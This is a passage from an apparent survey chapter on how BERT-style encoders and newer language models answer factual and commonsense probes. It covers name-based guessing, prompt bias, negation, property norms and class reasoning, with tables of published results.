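In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT-base on the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It predicted French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Most of these answers are wrong but fit the actor's name.

LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", is a version of the Google-RE and T-REx queries filtered twice to measure how much guessing from names contributes to correct answers. The first filter deletes a query if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch is produced by ____". It removes 12 percent of all queries and 81 percent of those about manufacturers.

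The second filter covers queries about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. It queries BERT about each part of the person's name, for example with "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". If the correct answer to the original query is among BERT's top three answers for any part of the name, the filter deletes the original query. It deletes more than half of the native-language queries.

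| Precision at one (%) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| After the first filter | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 |

Most of the drop comes from removing queries that contain the answer. But the second filter has a large effect on the few relations it covers, which the averages obscure. BERT-base falls from 72.2 to 45.8 percent on native languages and from 21.1 to 9.8 percent on T-REx birthplaces. The published scores and query counts imply that it got about 59 percent of the deleted birthplaces right. The filters matter less for capitals. BERT-base's score for naming a place's capital falls from 62.2 to 51.5 percent, because the first filter deletes queries in which the place's name contains the answer. Its score for naming the place a city is the capital of hardly changes.

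Poerner and colleagues have good evidence that the remaining queries are not harder in general, as they might be if they concerned more obscure people. They replaced each name in the input with a vector that identifies the person or thing but carries no information about spelling, and ran BERT-base again. This version scored 29.1 on all queries and 28.2 on LAMA-UHN, so the remaining queries are about as easy as the full set for a system that doesn't depend on names.

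The drop may include facts BERT remembered as well as ones it guessed. BERT may well have retained that Jean Marais spoke French, but the filter removes him because a correct answer wouldn't show whether BERT remembered the fact or guessed it from his name. The filter also keeps questions that can be answered correctly by giving a relation's most common answer. On the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, Zhong and colleagues report 21.8 percent for BERT-base with hand-written prompts, while always giving the most common answer gets 23.8 percent.

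### Prompts with a favourite answer

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI so that models couldn't gain by guessing common answers. It has the same 41 relations as T-REx and is similar in size, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. BERT-large's mean P@1 fell from 30.36 on LAMA to 16.47 on WIKI-UNI.

BERT-large's predictions barely changed between LAMA and the new test, WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers for a relation cover 48 percent of the queries in LAMA but 8 percent in WIKI-UNI. The model's five most frequent predictions cover 58 percent of the queries in LAMA and still 52 percent in WIKI-UNI. It kept predicting the same few popular cities as birthplaces, although WIKI-UNI contains a quite different set of people.

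Cao and colleagues then removed the subject. They gave BERT "[mask] was born in [mask]" and recorded its probabilities for the second gap, which can reflect only the prompt. For more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's predictions when the subjects were included. They describe the process as guided guessing, in which the prompt supplies a small set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

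This casts doubt on some of the "better" prompts from the previous section. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, replacing "used to work in ____" with "was born in ____" raised accuracy from 11 to 40 percent. The new prompt describes a different fact, but it does better because the cities BERT tends to predict after "was born in" happen to match the common answers in LAMA. Across three sets of prompts, a set scored higher when BERT's predictions without a subject were closer to LAMA's answers.

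Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT's good scores on LAMA mainly measure this match between prompts and answers. For the hand-written prompts, guessing without knowing the subject explains less of the score than this conclusion suggests. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) calculated the score from always giving the one answer the prompt itself makes most likely. They restricted BERT-base to answers of the right type, so its scores are higher than in the original LAMA study.

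| Accuracy (%) | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 37.1 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| Favourite answer of the hand-written prompt | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4 | 39.5 | 23.1 |
| Favourite answer of OptiPrompt | 16.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 |

Only about a seventh of BERT-base's LAMA score comes from the single answer that each hand-written prompt makes most likely. This somewhat understates the prompt's influence, since a bias towards several popular cities also produces lucky guesses. But lucky guesses are rare on WIKI-UNI, and BERT-base still gets 20 percent right. The subject of the query must therefore contribute a good deal, whether through its name or through stored facts.

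Part of the drop on WIKI-UNI probably comes from the facts it tests rather than from the prompts. An even spread of answers means more queries about small towns and minor companies, and encoders may store less information about those. When Jiang and colleagues gave every answer equal weight within LAMA, BERT-large still scored 25.7, well above its 16.47 on WIKI-UNI, which suggests that it stores fewer of WIKI-UNI's facts.

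OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts shrinks from 12 points on LAMA to 3 on WIKI-UNI. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, found a similar effect when they trained a model on factual queries. With the subject hidden, the model got 5 percent of LAMA right before this training and between 13 and 16 percent after each of three kinds of training, so the training had taught it to guess.

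A prompt's bias can also hide a fact. For "Albanians is affiliated with the ____ religion", BERT-base answers "Christian", as it tends to whatever the subject. Xu and colleagues corrected for this by running the prompt once with the subject and once without, and subtracting the second vector at the gap from the first:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{with subject}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{without subject}}$$

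The output layer then scores the answers using $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$. BERT-base's top answer is now "Muslim" for Albanians, "goaltender" instead of "midfielder" for the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak, and "Adobe" instead of "Intel" for the developer of the Digital Negative format. The correction lowers scores on LAMA, where the bias helps, by up to 16.7 points and raises them elsewhere by up to 10. So prompt bias inflates some estimates of BERT's knowledge and deflates others.

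### What examples and context add

Cao and colleagues also examined two ways of helping an encoder, one of which is to put completed examples before the query. Ten random examples, none containing the answer, raised BERT-large's precision from 30.4 to 36.2. Almost all of the gain came from identifying the right type of answer. For nationality, BERT-large had answered with words such as "French" where the data has "France", and the examples corrected that.

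Among answers of the right type, the examples did not help. The correct answer moved up in 33 percent of queries, moved down in 31 percent and kept its place in the rest. If examples don't help the model choose between one city and another, then most of the answers they brought to the top in Adolphs and colleagues' tests were already ranked ahead of the other cities. The examples revealed associations the model already had, though these could still be guesses based on a name.

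The other kind of help is a retrieved paragraph, which raised overall precision to 41.4. Precision rose from 34.8 to 64.1 when the paragraph contained the answer and fell slightly, from 25.4 to 23.3, when it did not. Overall precision was still 35.7 when the answer was blanked out, mostly because BERT could often work out the missing word from the rest of the text. Cao and colleagues call this answer leakage, and it means that gains from context are not evidence of recall.

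### Nearest neighbours of the right type

In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) examined whether BERT's sophistication still matters when the type of answer is given. They split each query into two steps. For "Paris is the capital of ____", the first step is to recognize that the answer is a country, and the second is to pick the country. They handled the first step by giving each system a list of all the answers that occur for the relation, about 151 on average.

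BERT-base then ranked the candidates in the usual way. Its competitor was fastText, a static embedding. A program looked up the vector for the subject $q$ and chose the candidate $c$ from the list $\mathcal{C}$ whose vector pointed in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{\mathbf{e}_q \cdot \mathbf{e}_c}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_q \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_c \rVert}$$

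If a name consisted of several vocabulary entries, the program averaged their vectors.

| Precision at one (%) | Vocabulary entries | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText, BERT's vocabulary | 30,000 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| fastText | 1 million | 41.2 | 33.4 |

With a large enough vocabulary, the static vectors beat BERT-base, and their lead was slightly larger on the queries with unhelpful names. In nine other languages, fastText with its largest vocabulary also outscored multilingual BERT.

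The static method receives "Paris" and a list of countries, but not the relation "is the capital of". It would give the same city for a person's place of birth and place of death if the two lists of candidates were the same. Its success therefore reveals a weakness in LAMA. Once the type of answer is fixed, a loose association between two names is usually enough to find the right one, and few queries require a system to distinguish one relation from another.

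The fastText vectors, which are trained on Wikipedia, contain some factual knowledge. A vector for Paris that lies close to the one for France, for example, captures some geography, as GloVe's did in the analogy tests. The comparison shows that BERT's advantage on these facts does not come from picking better among candidates.

Dufter and colleagues do credit BERT with working out the type of answer from the sentence, which is hard to do with static vectors, and with building usable representations of names from fragments. When both models use the same vocabulary, BERT's accuracy stays about level as names split into more pieces, while fastText's declines. When the researchers searched for nearest neighbours among vectors for isolated names taken from BERT's own layers, the results were far worse than BERT's cloze predictions. BERT may rely on associations much as fastText does, but it needs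 the whole sentence to retrieve them.

### Adding "not" or a misleading word

BERT-large completes "Birds cannot ____" with "fly", which someone who knows that birds can fly would not do. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's queries and counted how often a model's top answer stayed the same. For T-REx relations with one correct answer per subject, such as place of birth, the top answer stayed the same in 45 percent of queries for BERT-large and 89 percent for ELMo 5.5B, the ELMo version trained on more text.

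Some negated queries are odd tests. "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of ____" has thousands of true completions, and people rarely write such sentences, so the models have little text to learn from. Still, the models' rankings of the whole vocabulary usually changed less when Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" than when they replaced the subject. This supports the view that predictions depend on the subject. It also suggests that the encoders store something closer to an association between birds and flying than to the claim that birds fly, which a knowledge graph can assert in a triple.

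To test whether the shortage of negative sentences was the cause, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base network from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 subjects in 10 groups, and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Subjects in the same group shared properties. For 70 percent of the subjects, the training text contained both kinds of sentence ("x is good", "x is not bad"). For the rest, it contained only one kind, and the network had to infer the other.

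The network got 90 percent of the sentences from its training text right, including negative ones, but only 20 percent of the new ones. Kassner and Schütze then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, to label sentences as true or false, and it labelled every test sentence correctly. So BERT's design can handle negation, but it didn't learn to do so by predicting hidden words. The improvement was shown only in this small artificial world, and only for judging whole sentences, not for filling gaps.

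The other half of the study uses "primes", a term from psychology for words that influence a later response. Kassner and Schütze put a wrong answer in front of queries that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ____", BERT-large changed its answer from "fly" to "talk". The table gives the share of these queries that BERT-large no longer answered correctly.

| Answers lost (%) | Random word | Answer to another query | Wrong answer BERT had ranked high | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
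|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces (Google-RE) | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Capitals (T-REx) | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Other T-REx relations with one answer | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| ConceptNet | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

Without a priming word, BERT-large ranked Moscow narrowly ahead of Kiev as Alexine's birthplace. When "Kiev?" was added before the prompt, the model gave Kiev almost all the probability. Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT matches patterns in text more than it recalls facts.

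The conclusion that BERT guesses fits birthplaces better than capitals. BERT's training text consists of connected passages, in which a word that has just occurred is likely to occur again, so it is reasonable for a text predictor to give weight to a wrong answer such as "Kiev?" placed before the question. A strongly stored fact should withstand the wrong answer more often than a guess would. When the most tempting wrong answer comes first, BERT still gets about 70 percent of the capitals it had right, but almost none of the birthplaces. The name filters also reduce its score by a much larger share on birthplaces than on capitals.

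### How much is left?

One direct way to measure guessing is to ask an encoder about things it cannot have read about. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, collected about 34,600 facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's training. BERT-base got 18.8 percent right, compared with 29.1 percent on T-REx. The test is imperfect because a new page can describe an old subject that other articles had already mentioned, and because the two sets of queries have different relations and answers. Still, the result suggests that cues alone could produce a large part of a LAMA score.

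Even after filtering, BERT-large scores 23.0 on LAMA-UHN and 16.5 on WIKI-UNI. It also scores well above chance on BEAR, which controls for both cues. Each of these tests leaves some cues in place, so some of the remaining accuracy is still guesswork. But guessing from names and common answers poorly explains BERT's results on capitals. After both filters, BERT-base still names the right capital in 51.5 percent of queries, although no single answer is common enough there to be worth guessing.

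Informed guessing is also useful, because a system that suggests likely values for gaps in a knowledge graph can save an editor time. It is a fact about the world that Ceccaldi is an Italian name, and a historian with no other evidence would make the same inference. But the guesses are wrong for people whose lives don't match their names, and the output doesn't show which answers are guesses. Zhong and colleagues warn that a model optimised for factual prediction is likely to learn stereotypes in this way.

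### Guessing and recall in newer models

Larger generative models use the same shortcuts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had often used to study how models recall facts. They judged that the model probably relies on cues such as names for 510 of these, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

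They then built separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among a model's top three under at least five paraphrases. The models made thousands of confident predictions about people whose names came from a name generator. Consistent answers across paraphrases therefore don't prove recall, because a name can steer the model towards the same country each time.

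Recall and guessing look different inside these networks. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the vectors for the subject's name, then restored the network's original internal values one place at a time to see which of them brought the prediction back. The middle layers at the last word of the name were decisive for facts the model had probably memorised, but no single place stood out for predictions based on cues. A small classifier trained on these measurements distinguished recall, cue-based prediction, unsure guessing and ordinary text with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. Some of the difference may come from the names, because the cue-based examples all used invented ones and the recall examples used real ones. The researchers did not apply the method to encoders.

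Tests of current models often let them decline to answer, which BERT could not do. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools and other subjects, and invited them to reply "unknown". Another model judged the replies and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the name or the description in the question. Invented people scored at most 2 percent. On average, 40 percent of the models recognised a working researcher and 12 percent recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These scores are much better evidence of recall than cloze-test scores, because guessing a plausible nationality gets no credit.

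Models still guess sometimes when they are allowed to decline. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models the names of 995 public figures along with invented names, and told the models not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5 percent of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 15 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 percent. Some of those names may belong to real but little-known people, because the researchers excluded only the names of notable people.

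The models then labelled short texts about a person with a famous name. When the text contradicted the celebrity's real occupation, age or country, none of the three models gave the remembered answer. When the text left these details out, two models correctly answered that they could not tell, but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17 percent of cases. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer from a sentence about long walks and a vegetable garden. It produced no such labels when the same texts used only the celebrity's first name or surname, so the model was recalling a particular person rather than guessing from part of a name, as BERT did with Ceccaldi. All three models, however, often inferred gender from the name alone, for both celebrities and invented people, although they were instructed to use only the text.

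## What do they know about everyday concepts and their properties?

Most of the facts covered so far concern named people, places and organisations. Encoders also learn some facts about everyday concepts, such as that bears have fur and that people climb ladders. A concept's name rarely reveals its properties the way "Ceccaldi" suggests Italy, so guessing from names matters less here and word association matters more. "Bear" and "fur" often occur in the same texts, and a network that has learned only this can still complete "A bear has ____" correctly.

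### Property norms

To test for this kind of knowledge, researchers need a list of properties that most people would agree on. Psychologists had already compiled several such lists, called property norms, by asking people to describe concepts.

Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, recruited 123 native speakers of British English and showed each concept to 30 of them. For a word such as "zebra", participants listed at least five properties, choosing an opening for each from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of" or a free option) and completing it. The researchers merged answers that differed only in wording, such as "is for a child" and "is for children". They also split compound answers, so "has a long neck" also counts as "has a neck". A property's production frequency is the number of people who listed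 it. For "turtle", 23 people listed a shell, 18 swimming and 4 a tail.

The CSLB norms cover 638 concepts and include every property that at least two people listed. An older set, which McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 concepts and includes only properties that at least five of 30 people listed.

Norms are useful for testing encoders because they record shared, obvious knowledge in short phrases that are easy to turn into queries. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, found that many of LAMA's ConceptNet queries, by contrast, are long and contain irrelevant material. In one, the model has to fill in the colour of a banana at the end of a sentence about a monkey's meal.

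The main defect of norms is that people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Participants listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals in the CSLB norms (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022, *COMPS*). A researcher who treats every unlisted property as false will mark an encoder wrong for predicting that the other 146 breathe.

### From properties to a concept

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, hid a concept and gave the encoder the concept's properties as clues. For each of 266 concepts from the CSLB norms, they built ten queries by adding one property at a time, starting with the one most people had listed, for a total of 2,660 queries. The table shows three of the ten queries for "bear".

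| Clues added to "A ____ ..." | RoBERTa-large's top three |
|---|---|
| has fur | dog, cat, fox |
| is big, has claws | cat, bear, lion |
| has teeth, is an animal, eats, is brown, lives in woods | bear, wolf, cat |

The encoders ranked about 21,000 words, and Weir and colleagues scored them by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A correct answer in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, in tenth place 1/10, and the MRR is the average over all $N$ queries:

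$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

With one clue, RoBERTa-large has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23. Scores rise steeply over the first four or five clues, and with ten clues the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa reach between 0.5 and 0.85. RoBERTa-large does better with four clues than any of the others do with ten.

An MRR does not directly show how often the first guess is right. If a share $p$ of first guesses is right, the MRR is highest when the right answer comes second in all other cases, which gives $p + (1-p)/2$. An MRR of 0.85 therefore requires at least 70 percent of first guesses to be right, while an MRR of 0.5 is possible without any right first guesses if the right answer always comes second.

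Some of the errors are reasonable. After ten clues for "buffalo", RoBERTa-large's first guess is "cow", and Weir and colleagues say the clues don't distinguish a buffalo from a cow. For "tiger", the first guess is "cat", and one of the clues is "is a cat".

These encoders had no extra training for the task, so they must have learned the links between concepts and properties by predicting hidden words. The links could still be loose associations between words that appear together. For example, texts about helicopters mention rotors and pilots, and few other words go with both. Weir and colleagues didn't test a static embedding, so their result doesn't show how much of this knowledge depends on context.

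### From a concept to its properties

Weir and colleagues also reversed the task and had the encoders complete sentences such as "Everyone knows that a bear has ____". They compared the predictions with single-word answers people gave.

| People's answers for "bear has" | Number of people | RoBERTa-large's answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 27 | teeth | 36% |
| claws | 15 | claws | 18% |
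| teeth | 11 | eyes | 5% |
| cubs | 7 | ears | 3% |
| paws | 7 | horns | 2% |

Bears have eyes and ears; only "horns" is false. But people tend to list what distinguishes a bear from other animals, so agreement with the norms is low partly because people leave out some true properties.

The measure here is mean average precision, which suits queries with several right answers. For each right answer in the encoder's ranking, it takes the share of words up to and including that answer that are right. It averages these shares over all the right answers to a query, then averages the results over all queries. If the human list for "bear has" contained only the five words above, and "fur", "cubs" and "paws" came very low in RoBERTa-large's ranking, this query would score about 0.4.

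| Mean average precision | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| "is ____" | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| "is a ____" | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| "has ____" | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| "has a ____" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| "is made of ____" | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Both encoders predict categories and materials much better than qualities such as "small" or "cute". Their ranking of the correct answers correlates only weakly (0.39 or less) with how often people produce them.

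As with birthplaces, the models often repeat the same answer for different concepts. The two BERT models predict that nearly everything is made of wood, and every encoder except RoBERTa-large often predicts "dangerous" after "is". Removing "Everyone knows that" from the "has" queries lowers RoBERTa-large's score on them by nearly 0.3, almost to zero.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler looked more closely at adjectives by testing BERT with 11 sentence patterns on 509 nouns from the McRae norms. The best pattern, "most balloons are ____", put at least one adjective from the norms among BERT-large's top ten predictions for 56 percent of the nouns. Some singular patterns, such as "a balloon can be ____", did worse than listing the words that most often precede the noun in a huge collection of web text.

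They conclude that BERT has only marginal knowledge of these properties, though the norms somewhat understate what it knows. For "mittens", the norms list "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT's predictions include "thick", "white" and "black", which are all reasonable. Even people find such answers hard to judge, and two linguistics graduates who marked BERT's predictions as right or wrong agreed only moderately better than chance.

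### Class membership

Misra and colleagues avoided the problem of unlisted answers by comparing pairs of sentences. A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". They built 49,280 pairs from 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, using an extended version of the CSLB norms in which researchers had filled in missing properties by hand. They tested 22 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and several generative models.

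The test compares each correct concept with four wrong ones. For "has striped patterns", it compares a zebra with a bat, picked at random, and with a horse, a deer and a giraffe, which resemble the zebra by three different measures. The weakest model gets 71 percent right when the wrong concept is random, while the best model gets only 76 percent right when the wrong concept is similar. The models can mostly tell a lion from tea, but they often fail to choose a walrus over a shark for "is a mammal".

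A stricter score requires the model to choose the right concept over each of the four wrong ones, which happens 6.25 percent of the time by chance. The table gives the highest score any model reached on each kind of property.

| Kind of property | Example | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | is a mammal | 71 |
| Function | can keep the body warm | 57 |
| Visual | has webbed feet | 50 |
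| Encyclopedic | uses electricity | 48 |
| Other senses | makes grunting sounds | 43 |

Results are best by a wide margin for class membership, which fits the encoders' good scores on Weir and colleagues' "is a" queries. Text states such facts explicitly, as in "a banana is a fruit", and encyclopedia articles often begin that way.

More demanding tests of classes go much worse. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, arranged 446 concepts from Wikidata and DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, into a hierarchy, and built three tasks from it:

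- **Similarity.** The model picks the entity of the same kind as a given one from 21 candidates. For Inter Milan, the answer is another football club, Pohang Steelers, rather than Milan.
- **Properties.** The model judges whether a statement such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" is true.
- **Concepts in context.** The model picks the concept that a sentence supports. In "Dolly is running on the grassland", the intended answer is "animal", because nothing in the sentence shows that Dolly is a horse or even a mammal.

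| Accuracy (%) | Chance | BERT-base, untrained | BERT-base, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 4.8 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 79.5 |
| Properties | 50.0 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 91.4 |
| Concepts in context | 27.7 | 37.6 | 49.5 | 85.6 |

"Untrained" here means BERT received no training on the tasks. The test concepts came from different branches of the hierarchy than the fine-tuning concepts, so BERT could not simply memorise the answers.

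The similarity scores are low partly because Peng and colleagues removed every query that GloVe's vectors could solve, which penalises any model that relies on similar associations. BERT also ranked wrong candidates from a related class above those from an unrelated one, so it can tell an animal from a country more easily than a mammal from a bird.

Association also explains many of the errors on properties. In 78 percent of its errors, fine-tuned BERT accepted a false statement as true, and it did so more often when Wikipedia contained a passage with similar wording. In the context task, 73 percent of the wrong answers BERT gave without training on the task were the same as its answers when given no sentence, so they came from stored information about the entity rather than from the context.

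### What things are for

*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) studied both the properties of objects and their affordances, which are the actions people can take with them, such as wearing, kicking off or lacing up boots. Three workers judged each pairing of 514 objects with 50 properties, so that a property would not count as false just because nobody had listed it. Other workers described objects in photographs and chose verbs for what a person might do with them.

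The models then predicted whether an object has a property, whether it allows an action, and whether an action goes with a property. The last prediction requires inference. For example, if someone plugs in a robot, it uses electricity, and if something shatters, it is rigid.

Forbes and colleagues trained a small classifier on pairs of vectors from GloVe and ELMo, and fine-tuned all of BERT. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true pairs that get a "yes":

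$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table shows F1 calculated for each property or action separately and then averaged.

| Average F1 | Object and property | Object and action | Action and property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| ELMo | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Human expert | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

GloVe, ELMo and BERT all match objects with actions fairly well. Verbs and their objects often appear together in text, so the models have many examples of phrases like "wearing boots" to learn from. GloVe does about as well as ELMo, which suggests that context adds little. BERT does better than both, but its lead is harder to interpret because only BERT had all its weights adjusted for the task.

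No model beats random answers on actions and properties by this measure. Forbes and colleagues argue that text rarely mentions an action and a property together when one implies the other. BERT did best on functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and was weaker and less consistent on perceptual ones, such as being smooth.

The size of the gap between BERT and people on this task is uncertain. The human scores come from one expert's answers to 50 examples per task. When Forbes and colleagues pooled all the decisions instead of averaging by property, the expert scored only 0.40 and BERT 0.37. The labels for this task may therefore be noisy.

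*Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also supports the claim that inference about physical things is harder than association. In one question, models had to pick the reason nobody could put an elephant into a fridge. The right answer is that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, and a wrong one is that elephants are usually grey. On questions like this, with three options each, BERT-large got 44 percent right, RoBERTa-large 51 percent and people 98 percent.

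### What things look like and how they compare

The encoders also performed worse on perceptual properties in Weir and colleagues' concept-guessing task. RoBERTa-large identified concepts about equally well from functional and encyclopedic clues, but less well from visual ones. This is partly because visual clues rule out fewer candidates. The average perceptual property belongs to about six concepts in the norms, compared with about three for the average non-perceptual property.

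Misra and colleagues found a smaller gap than most earlier studies, with visual properties scoring slightly higher than encyclopedic ones. They suspect that others underestimated perceptual knowledge because their norms were incomplete. The original norms omitted "has teeth" for 22 of the 67 concepts it could apply to, including the kangaroo. Properties of sound, touch and taste still scored lowest. A common explanation is that people seldom write down what anyone can perceive (see the next section).

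Text contains a good deal of information about physical size and weight. *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons* (Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) trained a simple probe, with only about 100 examples for each attribute, to decide which of two objects is bigger, heavier, stronger, more rigid or faster, or whether they are about equal.

| Accuracy | Five attributes, mostly familiar objects | Size only, mostly new objects |
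|---|---|---|
| One word of the pair, GloVe | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ELMo | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BERT-base | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The first row is a check for surface cues, using a probe that receives only one of the two words. Such a probe can learn that "house" is usually the bigger object. The full probe does much better, and it also works for new pairs in which only a third of the words occurred in training. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the new pairs never include objects of equal size.

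The probe appears to work by placing all objects on one scale. In its linear form, it multiplies each word's vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ by a set of learned weights $\mathbf{u}$ to get a single number, $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{e}_w$, and predicts that the object with the larger number is bigger. Sorting words by this number reproduces almost all of the probe's accuracy on "bigger" and "smaller" pairs. One ordering built from GloVe runs from "eye" through "chair", "horse" and "house" to "sun". This kind of scale is less useful for recognising objects of equal size, and accuracy on those pairs was only 12 percent for BERT and 33 percent for GloVe.

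A static embedding therefore contains about as much of this physical knowledge as ELMo or BERT. The test favours static embeddings a little, because it gives the contextual encoders isolated words instead of sentences.

### All, most or some

All or nearly all bananas are healthy, but only some apples are red. Neither property norms nor ConceptNet triples such as (apple, HasProperty, red) record this difference. Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested whether BERT had learned it, using judgments from three English speakers about how many members of a class have each property.

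They hid the first word of sentences such as "____ bananas are healthy" and compared 788 properties that hold for all or most members with 808 that hold for fewer. An encoder that had learned the difference would rank "all" and "most" higher for the first group and "some" higher for the second.

| Mean reciprocal rank, BERT-large | Properties of all or most members | Properties of fewer members |
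|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.220 | 0.221 |
| "most" | 0.235 | 0.196 |
| "some" | 0.201 | 0.166 |

"All" ranks equally high in both groups, and "some" ranks higher in the group where it is wrong. Only "most" ranks higher in the group where it is right. The test is crude, because "the" also fits the gap and leaves very little probability for the other words. It was the top prediction for 86 percent of the properties in the first group.

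A classifier trained on BERT's vectors revealed somewhat more of this knowledge. It used the vectors for a noun with and without an adjective to predict whether the adjective describes a typical property, as in "red strawberry", or an incidental one, as in "rotten strawberry". None of the test adjectives appeared in its training data. It reached 66 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent using fastText's static vectors and about 51 percent for always answering "typical". Fine-tuning BERT raised accuracy to 70 percent.

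Fine-tuned BERT also came close to human performance at judging whether adding an adjective to a sentence introduces new information, with an F1 of 0.70 compared with 0.73 for humans. But a program that always gave the usual answer for each adjective scored 0.68, so reaching most of BERT's score requires no knowledge of the noun.

### From a class to its members

If mammals have a property, so do horses. A graph can store the property once, for the whole class, and software can derive it for every member by following the links. An encoder has no such procedure built in, but might have learned to behave as if it did.

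Peng and colleagues tested models by asking whether a property holds at each level of a chain of concepts, such as horse, mammal and animal. "Raises its young on milk," for example, is true of horses and mammals but not of animals in general. A chain counted as correct only if every answer in it was right. Fine-tuned BERT-base got 23.2 percent of the chains right, and people got 91.2 percent.

Some of that gap arises because passing a chain takes several correct judgments. The chance score of 7.2 percent corresponds to calling about 3.8 coin flips in a row. If each of BERT's judgments were right 68.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about $0.681^{3.8}$, or 23 percent, of the chains, which is almost exactly its actual score. People get 91.4 percent of single statements right, so on the same assumption they would pass only about 71 percent of the chains. Their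 judgments about a chain seem to depend on each other, as they would if people reasoned from the hierarchy, and BERT's apparently don't.

Misra and colleagues tested models with invented animals. They measured the probability of "can fly" after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug", then replaced "robin" with "penguin". No model could have memorised a fact about wugs, but one could still pass by associating "robin" with "fly". A harder version prevents this by mentioning both birds: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The model must now give "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax when the rest of the text is identical.

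| Test | Average accuracy of 22 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Familiar animals | 67.1 |
| Invented animal | 68.9 |
| Invented animal, distractor first | 59.2 |
| Invented animal, distractor just before the question | 47.2 |

Accuracy fell to about chance (50 percent) when the distractor came right before the question. The models had learned which words go together but mostly could not keep track of which new name belonged to which bird. BERT and its relatives lost accuracy with the distractor in either position, without a clear pattern. Generative models lost far more accuracy when the distractor was near the question, and this effect grew with model size. GPT-J, the largest of the 22 models with 6 billion parameters, scored 26 points below chance because it usually assigned the property to whichever animal came last.

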